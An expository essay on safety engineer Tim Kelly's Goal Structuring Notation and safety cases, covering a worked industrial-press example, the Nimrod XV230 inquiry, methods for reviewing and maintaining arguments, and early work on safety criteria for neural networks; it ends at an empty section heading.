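# Tim Kelly on safety cases and the assurance of autonomous and AI systems

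## Kelly's notation for safety arguments, shown on an industrial press

Tim Kelly is a British safety engineer who spent most of his career at the University of York. Engineers know him mainly for his work on the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams the claims and evidence in the argument that a system is safe. He started in 1991 as a sponsored student at a Rolls-Royce software centre in Derby. In *60 Seconds with…Tim Kelly* (2020), an interview in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association for system safety practitioners, he recalled that the software engineering attracted him first. Seeing software control aircraft engines then drew him towards the methods for getting it right. He joined York as a research student in 1994 and rose to professor. In 2019 he left the post and, newly ordained in the Church of England, became assistant curate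 of Beverley Minster.

A research group at York, not Kelly alone, devised the notation in the early 1990s in two publicly funded projects, ASAM and ASAM-II (short for "A Safety Argument Manager"). According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of the impact of this research, the group first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety documents. In that model, a claim rests on data, and a general rule justifies the step from the data to the claim. But the industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, in which designers break a broad goal for a system into smaller ones. The early versions of the notation had no agreed definition, and Rolls-Royce and other companies applied them inconsistently.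 Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), gave the symbols a clear meaning and gave engineers a step-by-step method for building an argument with them.

### From rules to arguments

Safety regulation used to consist mainly of prescriptive rules, such as construction codes for pressure vessels, and an operator who met them could claim to be safe. Two British disasters in 1988, on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform and on the railway at Clapham, helped change this. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) observed that the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly, although neither accident came from total ignorance of safety or a complete absence of standards. Regulations for offshore installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994 shifted the burden onto operators, who now had to produce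 a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context.

Under prescriptive rules, most of the reasoning stays with the regulator. Kelly describes a prescriptive requirement as a third party's high-level safety argument, because the people who wrote it believed that meeting it brings some degree of safety. A company can obey such a rule without knowing why it exists, so it may not notice that its own plant differs from those the rule was written for. Goal-based regulation sets the objective and makes the company supply the reasoning, but the safety case must still identify and address every prescriptive requirement that applies.

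Kelly wanted the argument to be "clear, comprehensive and defensible". He included "acceptably" in the definition because absolute safety is unattainable, so the case has to compare the system with some notion of tolerable risk. He included "context" because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. His example is a house brick, which nobody could prove safe without saying what it is for.

In the safety cases that Kelly reviewed, engineers often neglected the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining how it bore on safety. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, described the same problem in 1995. The three had to annotate and cross-reference real industrial safety cases before they could follow the argument, which often turned out to be convincing. The fault lay more in the presentation than in the engineering. Neither paper gives a count,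 so this evidence rests on the reviewers' experience. Kelly concluded that a safety case needs both argument and evidence, because argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained.

### The notation

Free text can express a good argument, but many engineers do not write clearly, and cross-references soon make the argument hard to follow. GSN uses a different shape for each kind of element in the argument. The definitions below follow SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018).

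| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim about the system that the argument must support | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that breaks a goal into sub-goals | Argue over every identified operating hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Inspection report |
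| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes what a goal or strategy means and where it applies | Press design |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | All credible hazards are on the list |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or a choice of strategy | A safety standard permits this approach |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a goal or strategy to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed.

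Each arrow is an assertion. When two sub-goals sit beneath a goal, the author is asserting that the truth of both is enough to establish that goal. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where the author attaches them, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A goal must be a full statement that could be true or false, but a solution is only a noun phrase, because someone must state what a test report shows before there is a claim to assess.

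### Six steps on a press

Kelly's method builds the diagram from the top down in six steps. SCSC illustrates the steps with a fictional automated press, a machine that closes a heavy plunger, at the CCC Whatford Plant.

1. **Identify the goals.** The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant. An author who starts with a narrower claim skips the objective that the reader cares about most.
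2. **State their basis.** "Press", "operate" and the name of the plant each get a context element that points to a document. "Acceptably safe" gets none, on purpose: the whole argument underneath defines it.
3. **Choose a strategy.** The author picks two, one that addresses all identified operating hazards and one that shows compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations. A strategy resembles the note "divide both sides by *y*" between two lines of algebra. It explains the step, but the claims carry the argument.
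4. **State the basis of the strategy.** "All identified operating hazards" means nothing without a list, so the author attaches the list as context, and does the same for the standards.
5. **Elaborate the strategy.** The hazard list yields three goals: that the design sufficiently mitigates the hazards of the plunger trapping the operator's hands, of the drive machinery trapping the hands, and of the drive machinery trapping the upper body. The standards yield three more, covering British work-equipment regulations, the Machinery Directive, and IEC 61508, the international standard for programmable safety systems. Each new goal sends the author back to step 1.
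6. **Identify solutions.** The goal about hands in the drive machinery splits in two: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report on the design supports the claim about the cage. The claim about tampering still needs more argument.

Sometimes the evidence does not fully support the claim above it. The author then has to weaken that claim and work back up the diagram, checking whether each higher claim still holds. An author who does this honestly may end up weakening a whole line of argument in the safety case.

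### Inside the control system

A cage can keep hands out of the belts, but the press also needs a reliable control system to keep the plunger from closing at the wrong moment. The top goal of Kelly's argument for this system is that its logic is fault free. He supports the goal with two strategies, arguing first that the logic satisfies all the safety requirements on the control system and second that it is free of every identified software hazard. The second strategy adds to the first because software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions.

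Three goals support the requirements strategy. The first is that the press halts if the controls jam on. The second is that it aborts the stroke if the operator releases the controls before the point of no return, after which the press can no longer stop. The third is that the system halts and sounds a klaxon if any single component fails. These goals rest on claims about the software's state machine, which models the controller's possible states and the events that move it between them. For example, the "abort" transition must include the button signal going false. The evidence includes the state machine itself and the results of black-box tests, which check the program's outputs for given inputs without examining its internal workings.

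The hazards strategy has two goals: only a component failure can cause the press to open unintentionally, and only a component failure can cause it to close unintentionally. (Kelly's diagram puts the words "after the point of no return" in the goal on opening, while the text puts them in the goal on closing.) Two solutions support the goal on closing. The first is a set of results from a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event, here a hand trapped in the press because of a command error, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts call each smallest sufficient combination of causes a cut set. If every cut set contains a failed component, the controller cannot close the press on a hand while all its parts work. The second solution is a set of tests that directly target the hazard. Each solution partly makes up for the other's limits, since the fault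 tree covers every combination of causes in the model but includes any mistakes in the model, while the tests exercise the real system but only in the situations someone thought to try.

The diagram makes it fairly easy to see how much the argument leaves open. The hazards strategy covers only *identified* software hazards, so a hazard that nobody identified does not appear in the diagram, even as a missing circle or a diamond. The requirements strategy doesn't help if the engineers wrote the wrong requirements. The goal on closing allows for component failures, but the klaxon goal covers only single failures, so neither covers two simultaneous failures. "Fault free" is also a far stronger claim than any finite set of tests can establish. An author can at least record "all credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption, so that reviewers can see and challenge it. Kelly and colleagues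 later moved such doubts into a separate confidence argument. But SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument somebody asserts, and that drawing it does not make it true.

A gap like this costs little to fix while the press exists only on paper. Kelly recounts how engineers at British Nuclear Fuels settled the design of the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield before anyone considered the safety case. The safety department then found significant hazards and could not make a convincing case. An expensive redesign also had serious problems. Only the third redesign, which considered the safety case from the start, produced a plant that the company could defend. Kelly therefore favoured writing the case in stages alongside the design, as British defence standards had begun to require. A preliminary version outlines the argument, an interim one follows the initial design, and an operational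 one comes just before service. A half-finished goal structure helps here because the customer and regulator can object to the approach before anyone has paid for the evidence.

### Reusing the argument and dividing it

Much of the press argument would apply to other machines, and engineers have long copied safety arguments from one project to the next. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid explained that this is dangerous because the new system's context may differ slightly from the old one's, which can undermine a critical assumption, and because nobody can trace where a faulty argument has spread. They proposed the safety case pattern, a reusable argument structure with blanks for the particular system. The idea came from software designers, who had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander's studies of why some buildings and courtyards work. In GSN a blank appears in curly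 brackets, as in "{Hazard X}", and extra symbols mark where the author must repeat a goal for every hazard or choose between alternatives. The diagram comes with written notes on where the pattern applies and, more importantly for safety, where it does not.

Their worked example uses the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, known in Britain as ALARP. Suppose the blank is filled in with the hazard that the plunger traps the operator's hands. If the engineers class the risk as intolerable, they must eliminate the hazard or bring the risk down to a lower class. If they class it as tolerable, they must support three claims: the hazard is unavoidable in a machine that brings some benefit, they have taken measures to reduce the risk, and any further reduction would have a disproportionate cost. If they class it as negligible, they need a risk analysis to show it. The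 pattern provides none of the evidence. It also fails if the definitions of the three classes leave gaps between them, or if nobody has agreed what "disproportionate" means. Kelly and McDermid listed the industrial press argument as the only known use, so the pattern was then a sensible proposal with little record of use.

Engineers can use patterns to reuse an argument across systems, and modules to divide the argument for a single system so that they can change one part without reopening the rest. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed modules for integrated modular avionics, in which an aircraft's functions share a common set of computers and engineers can rearrange them during the aircraft's life. A safety case for one fixed arrangement loses that flexibility, and a safety case for every possible arrangement costs too much. Kelly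 therefore divided the safety case roughly as engineers divide the hardware and software. Each module has an interface that lists the goals it supports, the goals it needs other modules to support, its evidence, its context, and anything it uses from elsewhere. An "away goal" is a claim in one module whose supporting argument is in another.

Suppose the maker of the press buys its controller from a supplier. The argument for the whole press depends on the claim that the control logic is fault free, which the supplier's module supports. Before joining the two modules, the engineers match the goal that one requires with the goal that the other supports. They also check that the modules' context and evidence are consistent and that every cross-reference refers to an item that exists. They then record the result as a contract. If the supplier later rewrites the software, it can replace its entire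 argument, and the argument for the press still holds as long as the new module satisfies the contract.

The weak point is the check for agreement, which Kelly admits is easy to state and hard to carry out. One module's evidence may rest on an unstated assumption that two parts fail independently, while in another module's model of the system they depend on each other. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm that unexposed assumptions can do when engineers reuse a component. Sound modules alone also don't make a system safe, so the case needs further modules on how the parts interact. Ye and Kelly (2004), in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, used such contracts for off-the-shelf software that the buyer cannot see inside. Ibrahim Habli, another York researcher, applied these extensions to product lines, which are families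 of systems that share parts.

### Uptake

GSN is now the most commonly used notation for safety arguments, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which also mentions an alternative called Claims, Argument, Evidence. By 2003 Kelly could list applications that included Eurofighter avionics, the Jubilee Line extension of the London Underground and the controls of Rolls-Royce Trent engines. Companies told him that the diagrams helped developers, assessors and regulators understand one another and agree sooner. This is plausible, but it is user opinion rather than measurement. Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly likewise write in *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* (2004) that their military aerospace project chose GSN for its "perceived merits" of easy construction and clear review.

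Users from industry and universities published a community standard for GSN in November 2011. The SCSC now maintains it, and Version 3, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added confidence arguments and a way to draw challenges to a claim. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case, and its guidance cites Kelly's thesis and describes GSN as a suitable technique. York also helped lead work on the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common data model for software tools that handle such arguments. The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium, publishes SACM. A draft annex to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* explains that SACM can represent every concept in GSN, though not always one for one.

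GSN is not compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows it in any safety case and notes that other methods exist. British military aviation still adopted it widely. Adelard, a company that sells software for drawing GSN diagrams, reported that 75% of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. The University of York repeated the figure in an account with data from September 2013. Both organisations had an interest in a high figure, and it doesn't measure how good the arguments were.

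## The Nimrod safety case and why safety arguments fail

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, traced the fire to fuel touching a hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

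Quite possibly, no part of the aircraft had failed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, fuel most likely overflowed through a tank's blow-off valve during refuelling and ran back along the fuselage into the bay that held the duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed. Designers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning system that drew on it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Kelly's argument for the press controls traced every unintended movement to a failed component, and an argument of that form could have missed this hazard.

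The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case contained basic errors of fact, and he concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

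| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
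| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Aircrew could have corrected the second claim, and maintainers could have corrected the fourth. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The engineers did list a fire from the duct as hazard H73. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later classed H73 as tolerable. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption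 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced writing the safety case to paperwork.

### Paper safety and risk cases

Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety", a culture that produces documents declaring equipment safe at the expense of making it safe. He listed twelve shortcomings common to military safety cases. Project teams hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Their reports gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints.

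Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated his recommendation that the armed forces call them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single, concise risk case for its whole life. The regulator and the services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers.

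Like Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, he also thought it counterproductive to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that engineers should have written during the original design. For an old aircraft, they preferred to start from current operations and ask what information people need to manage the risks. They also thought the argument should be that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". With this wording, the author must at least say which risks, though a complacent team can still assume they are controlled. The Military Aviation Authority did not adopt the new name, and its manual still refers to safety cases.

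The Review was fairly favourable to GSN. The University of York quotes its description of the notation as "a useful structured way of presenting a complex safety argument". But Haddon-Cave also complained about outsized GSN charts that consultants produced in back offices. In 2017 he added that he had seen drawings yards long, and warned that the desired conclusion can end up determining the reasoning. His example was the top goal "fault free", which is also the top goal of Kelly's argument for the press controls.

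### Kelly's seven traps

Kelly had described many of these failings in an article for the SCSC's newsletter in January 2008, 21 months before the Review appeared. "Are Safety Cases Working?" names seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual. The Review cites the article, and Haddon-Cave suggested making it compulsory reading for many people who sell safety cases. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, covers the Nimrod shortcomings and traps in an appendix to its guide.

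Some of the traps come from treating the safety case as an afterthought. Engineers write an "apologetic safety case" when the design is final and redesign would cost too much, so they assemble whatever evidence exists and explain why each defect is acceptable. Kelly's "biggest bear-trap" was the document-centric view, in which the aim is to deliver a document, so a company can have a safety case report without having a safety case. "Shelf-ware" is a safety case that nobody opens after the regulator has accepted it. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

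Other traps concern the argument itself. An "approximation to the truth" leaves out imperfections, for instance when a diagram includes the claim that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, with only a reference to the hazard log as support. The Nimrod safety case fits this description well, since 40% of its hazards were open. "Prescriptive safety cases" follow a standard clause by clause or force every system into a familiar structure. Kelly thought an organisation should worry when all the safety cases in its field start to look the same, a warning that also applies to his own reusable patterns.

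He also described an "imbalance of skills", in which industry recognises the skill of writing safety cases more readily than the skill of challenging them. Although Kelly had done more than any other engineer to define GSN, the last trap he warned of was the "illusion of pictures", the false confidence that people get from complex, coloured, hyperlinked diagrams.

### Trying to defeat an argument

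Six months earlier, in July 2007, Kelly had published a method for reviewing safety arguments, which could help to correct the imbalance of skills. SCSC includes it in the GSN standard. The reviewer takes four steps in order of difficulty and then audits the evidence. If a step fails, there may be little point in going on, because an argument can look weak simply when its author has explained it badly. The method can be tried on the reasoning behind the Nimrod safety case: *the aircraft is acceptably safe because it has flown safely for 30 years.*

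The reviewer starts by working out what the argument is. For a written report, the reviewer can mark claims, assumptions and evidence in different colours and then redraw the argument in GSN. A reviewer who can't draw it probably hasn't understood it. The Nimrod argument has one goal (the aircraft is acceptably safe), one solution (its service record) and no stated strategy.

The second step checks the form of the argument for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence that supports no claim. The bare Nimrod argument passes. It would fail if the team had classed hazards as tolerable because the aircraft was "safe anyway", and then cited those tolerable hazards to show that the aircraft was safe.

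Next the reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for anyone to judge the argument. The argument leaves out important context, including which aircraft flew for 30 years and on what missions. When the safety case was finished in 2005, the fleet had flown with permanent refuelling equipment for only about 16 years. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

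Only in the fourth step does the reviewer attack the argument. The standard offers six tests:

- **Coverage:** does the support extend to the whole conclusion?
- **Dependency:** do apparently separate lines of evidence share a flaw?
- **Definition:** is the claim too narrow or too loose to be useful?
- **Directness:** does the evidence address the claim itself?
- **Relevance:** does it concern this system, in this version?
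- **Robustness:** how much could the evidence change before the claim failed?

The 30-year record is weak on relevance because part of it concerns an earlier configuration, and weak on coverage because it can only reveal dangers that have already appeared. Even a perfect record would support a weaker claim than it seems to. Suppose the fleet had flown 100,000 hours in its final configuration without a fire of this kind. If such fires occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn), which drops below 5% only when λ is greater than about 3/*n*. The record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one fire in 33,000 hours. To support a claim of one fire in a million hours at the same confidence, the fleet would need about three million hours without a fire.

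The reviewer can also bring in facts that the author left out. In a *rebuttal*, those facts support the opposite conclusion. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Earlier accidents had destroyed three Nimrods, including one that its crew ditched after a fire they could not suppress. The claim that the Nimrod had "flown safely" was therefore not quite true.

*Undercutting* an argument means accepting its evidence but showing that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The SCSC's example is a driver doing 80 mph, who seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone adds that the road is private. In the Nimrod's case, the reviewer could accept the whole service record but point out that fuel could have reached the hot duct on any flight that involved refuelling, so the earlier crews may have been lucky. Someone can always think of another undercutting fact,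 so the reviewer has to judge when to stop.

Auditing the evidence is the simplest part. The reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim attached to it. The SCSC gives the example of a claim that engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log, which the reviewer tests by reading the log. On the Nimrod, this check would have found H73 still open and unclassified.

### Writing down the doubts

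Kelly's review method relies on a critic to find the gaps after the author has finished. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, asks the author to record gaps from the start. The paper found that engineers usually mix two arguments, one about how the design controls hazards and another about why anyone should trust that argument. The combined argument tends to ramble because engineers include anything that might bear on safety.

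Their solution, the assured safety argument, separates the two. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system that have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. Reasons for trusting those claims go into a confidence argument. A black rectangle on a link in the GSN diagram, called an assurance claim point, shows where each piece of the confidence argument attaches. There are three places for one:

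- on an **inference**, where the author asserts that the sub-goals are enough to establish the goal
- on a link to **context**, where the author asserts that a hazard list or design document is appropriate and trustworthy
- on a link to a **solution**, where the author asserts that the evidence is good enough for the claim

At each point the author has to persuade a sceptic that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the assurance deficits (the gaps in knowledge that reduce confidence), and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. To defend a remaining deficit, the author can argue that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would still hold if the claim were wrong.

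In the worked example, an insulin pump, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. The researchers accept this deficit because users have reported no such problem and because tests on the real pump would expose a mismatch. The example shows how the method works, but also how easily a team could spend its effort on remote doubts.

On the Nimrod, the method would first have removed "30 years of flying" as direct support for the top goal, because the record does not explain how the design controls any hazard. The author would need a claim such as "the risk of fuel igniting on the cross-feed duct is sufficiently mitigated", and might support it with data on leaks. Each of the three kinds of link is then open to question. The inference assumes that rare leaks mean a low risk of fire, but fuel could also reach the bay by overflowing during refuelling,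 as had happened on earlier flights. The context describes the bay as having a fire suppression system, which an engineer could have checked by looking inside an aircraft. The evidence gives a leak rate that maintainers would have recognised as far too low.

The argument depends heavily on all three, so the author could not dismiss these deficits. Hawkins and colleagues offer four remedies: change the design, restrict how people use the system, strengthen the safety argument with independent evidence, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. For the Nimrod, this might have meant fitting fire suppression or shutting off the duct around refuelling.

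A full confidence argument can be impractical for a large system, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest prioritizing the assertions that support the most important risk reductions. This is sensible, but it relies on the team knowing which risks matter most, and the Nimrod team had classed the fatal one as tolerable. The evidence for the method is also thin. Its inventors report clearer arguments and a smaller core argument, but only from "preliminary experience".

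The separation also helps with the long-running question of how much a careful development process proves about the finished program. Reviews, test plans and qualified tools are process evidence, while results showing what the program does are product evidence. SCSC treats process evidence as indirect support for a claim about the product. Hawkins and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Habli and Kelly, place most process evidence in the confidence argument. A test showing that the press aborts its stroke when the operator lets go belongs in the safety argument, and the testers' competence is a reason to trust the result.

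York researchers later summarised their approach to software in the "4+1" principles. Under the first four, engineers should define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard, preserve the intent of those requirements as the design becomes more detailed, show that the software satisfies them, and find and deal with any hazardous behaviour the software introduces. The "+1" is that confidence in meeting these four principles should match the software's contribution to the risk. Graydon and Kelly also applied the method to safety standards, writing out the argument that a standard implies so that reviewers could examine it.

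### Leveson's objection and the missing evidence

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, sees a more basic problem than poor execution. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises her criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. GSN's top-down method seems especially exposed to this bias because the author starts by writing the conclusion the company wants.

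One reply is that written reasons are easier to challenge than unwritten ones. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, made this argument but conceded that many safety cases are retrospective. The contributor also admitted that the defence that these are not proper safety cases becomes less convincing the more people repeat it.

Richard Hawkins of York accepts more of the criticism. In his 2025 method, the top claim is a question to investigate. After each level of the argument, the engineers look for ways it could be wrong and deal with them before developing the next level. An independent review follows, and the engineers keep updating the case while the system is in use. Hawkins argues that the process has to improve but that existing notations already provide everything this requires.

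The Nimrod case mostly supports Kelly's view. Better notation can help with obscure language, hidden assumptions, missing links and arguments that bury the main hazards in detail. It can also help a critic attach a doubt to a specific point in the argument. But it couldn't have made BAE Systems disclose its open hazards, made QinetiQ read the reports or ensured that a maintainer was involved. Better notation can only partly address confirmation bias. A confidence argument requires the author to mention counter-evidence, but an author who wants the system approved can fill in that part as carelessly as the rest. A critic with the time, access and authority to say no would probably help more than further additions to the notation.

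It is still unclear whether safety cases make systems safer overall. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) called the evidence for their value poor, although all three work at York, where much of the method originated. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and his colleagues described reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Haddon-Cave's finding that a careful safety case would have saved XV230 is strong evidence about one accident, but it can't show how often safety cases prevent accidents or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Some critics would prefer detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry.

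A direct test would be difficult. An experiment could compare how many planted errors reviewers find in a GSN diagram and in ordinary prose, but this would test only the notation, not how people write, review and act on safety cases. Companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice, and few publish their safety cases. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too. They propose observing real projects and comparing rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including explanations in which safety cases do harm. The answer would affect which tools are worth building. If the main benefit of writing a safety case is that engineers come to understand their system better, software that writes the argument for them could remove that benefit.

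## Safety arguments for software that learns or adapts

Engineers usually write a safety case before a system enters service, so the case relies on predictions and assumes the system will stay as they analysed it. The Nimrod changed in stages over about twenty years, which left time to analyse it again, but software that learns while it runs can change within seconds. According to *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, the University of York's account of its research up to 2020, it was always questionable to assume that engineers can assess risk once, before deployment, and the assumption is clearly invalid for systems that adapt in operation.

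### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly first dealt with changes that people make. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which he wrote with McDermid in 1999, sets out how to update a safety case during a system's life. A safety argument connects requirements, evidence and context, and any of these can change. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a requirement to prevent this. Service records may show that a component fails more often than engineers predicted. Changes in context can be harder to notice. A train driver may hear a warning buzzer so often that cancelling it becomes a reflex, while the safety case still assumes that drivers act on it.

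The engineers first find the element of the goal structure that the change affects and put a cross over it. They then follow the arrows to see what else may be in doubt. A faulty solution casts doubt on the goals above it, while a faulty context element affects the goal or strategy it belongs to and everything beneath. This search is deliberately pessimistic, so the engineers have to judge which of the possible effects are real and should record why they dismissed the others.

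The engineers repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence. They can weaken a claim, narrow the context, gather new evidence or change the design. A repair can damage another part of the argument, so they check each one in the same way.

Kelly and McDermid's example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in less than five seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. If the engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, they cross out its results, which undermines the 2.7-second claim and may threaten the five-second claim it supports. But the tests still support the five-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they change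 the 2.7-second claim to match, and the five-second claim still holds. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommended building arguments with independent lines of evidence and with safety margins, which they compared to a crumple zone.

The method can only follow links that someone has drawn. A new failure rate for one component may invalidate a fault tree elsewhere in the safety case, but GSN does not normally show links between pieces of evidence. A person must also recognise the change, judge its effects and choose a repair. That is workable for a reactor that engineers modify occasionally, but not for a controller that adjusts itself many times during a flight.

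### Making a neural network readable

An artificial neural network learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between simple units. By the early 2000s, companies used such networks in medicine, industry and defence, but mostly to give advice. Nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for letting one make critical decisions. Developers usually pointed to a low error rate on test examples. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly argued that this was not enough, because it treats the network as a black box, and analysts cannot search for hazards in a function they cannot read. They proposed four safety criteria, drawn as goals in GSN.

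| Criterion | What it requires | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | The network maps inputs to outputs as intended, at least over a part of the task where engineers have dealt with every hazard | Analysis of individual neurons and weights |
| Stable learning | Behaviour is predictable from the training examples, and further learning does not spoil an output that was right | Limits on learning, derived from hazard analysis |
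| Tolerance of faulty inputs | The network stays safe when an input lies outside the specified set | Detecting and suppressing such inputs |
| No hazardous outputs | The output stays within safe limits whatever the input | Output monitors or bounds |

To meet the criteria, Kurd and Kelly turned to "hybrid" networks, which store their knowledge as rules that people can read. *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) describes how to develop them. Experts write down what they know about the task as rules, and safety engineers analyse those rules for hazards. An algorithm then builds the rules into a network, which refines them and adds new ones as it trains. Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the rules, look for new hazards, and either correct the rules by hand or prepare further training data. Before the network enters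 service, they work out how far each rule could safely change and build those limits in. In service, the network may tune its existing rules within the limits, but it may not change its structure.

Kurd and Kelly designed the "safety critical artificial neural network" for this process. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), they built it on an existing type of network whose behaviour engineers can express as fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "hot" instead of sharp thresholds. They had already tried the design on a computer model of a jet engine in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), where the controller could adapt as the engine wore out. The trial supports the idea that a network can keep learning within fixed limits, but it used the designers' own simulation tool, not a running engine.

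Tighter limits make the safety argument easier but allow the network to learn less. Kurd and Kelly mentioned the extreme case, in which a network learns only during development.

Today's large networks can most easily meet the criteria that rely on input filters and output monitors, because neither requires anyone to understand how the network works internally. But Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. Engineers can specify such a set for a fuel valve, but not for a model that answers any question in ordinary language.

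Stable learning remains a concern even when a developer freezes a model's weights after training. The model then forgets nothing in service, but the next version may fail on cases the old one handled correctly. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that a company building on another firm's model may not control when the new version arrives.

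The criterion of correct function depended most on small, readable networks. Developers train a large language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. As Lee and colleagues explain, no full specification of its behaviour exists, so developers have no target function to check the model against. Researchers can interpret some of the mechanisms inside a large network, but they can't extract a complete set of rules and analyse each one for hazards. Developers therefore now have to rely far more on tests of behaviour, which Kurd and Kelly thought inadequate on their own.

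### Letting an aircraft adapt to damage

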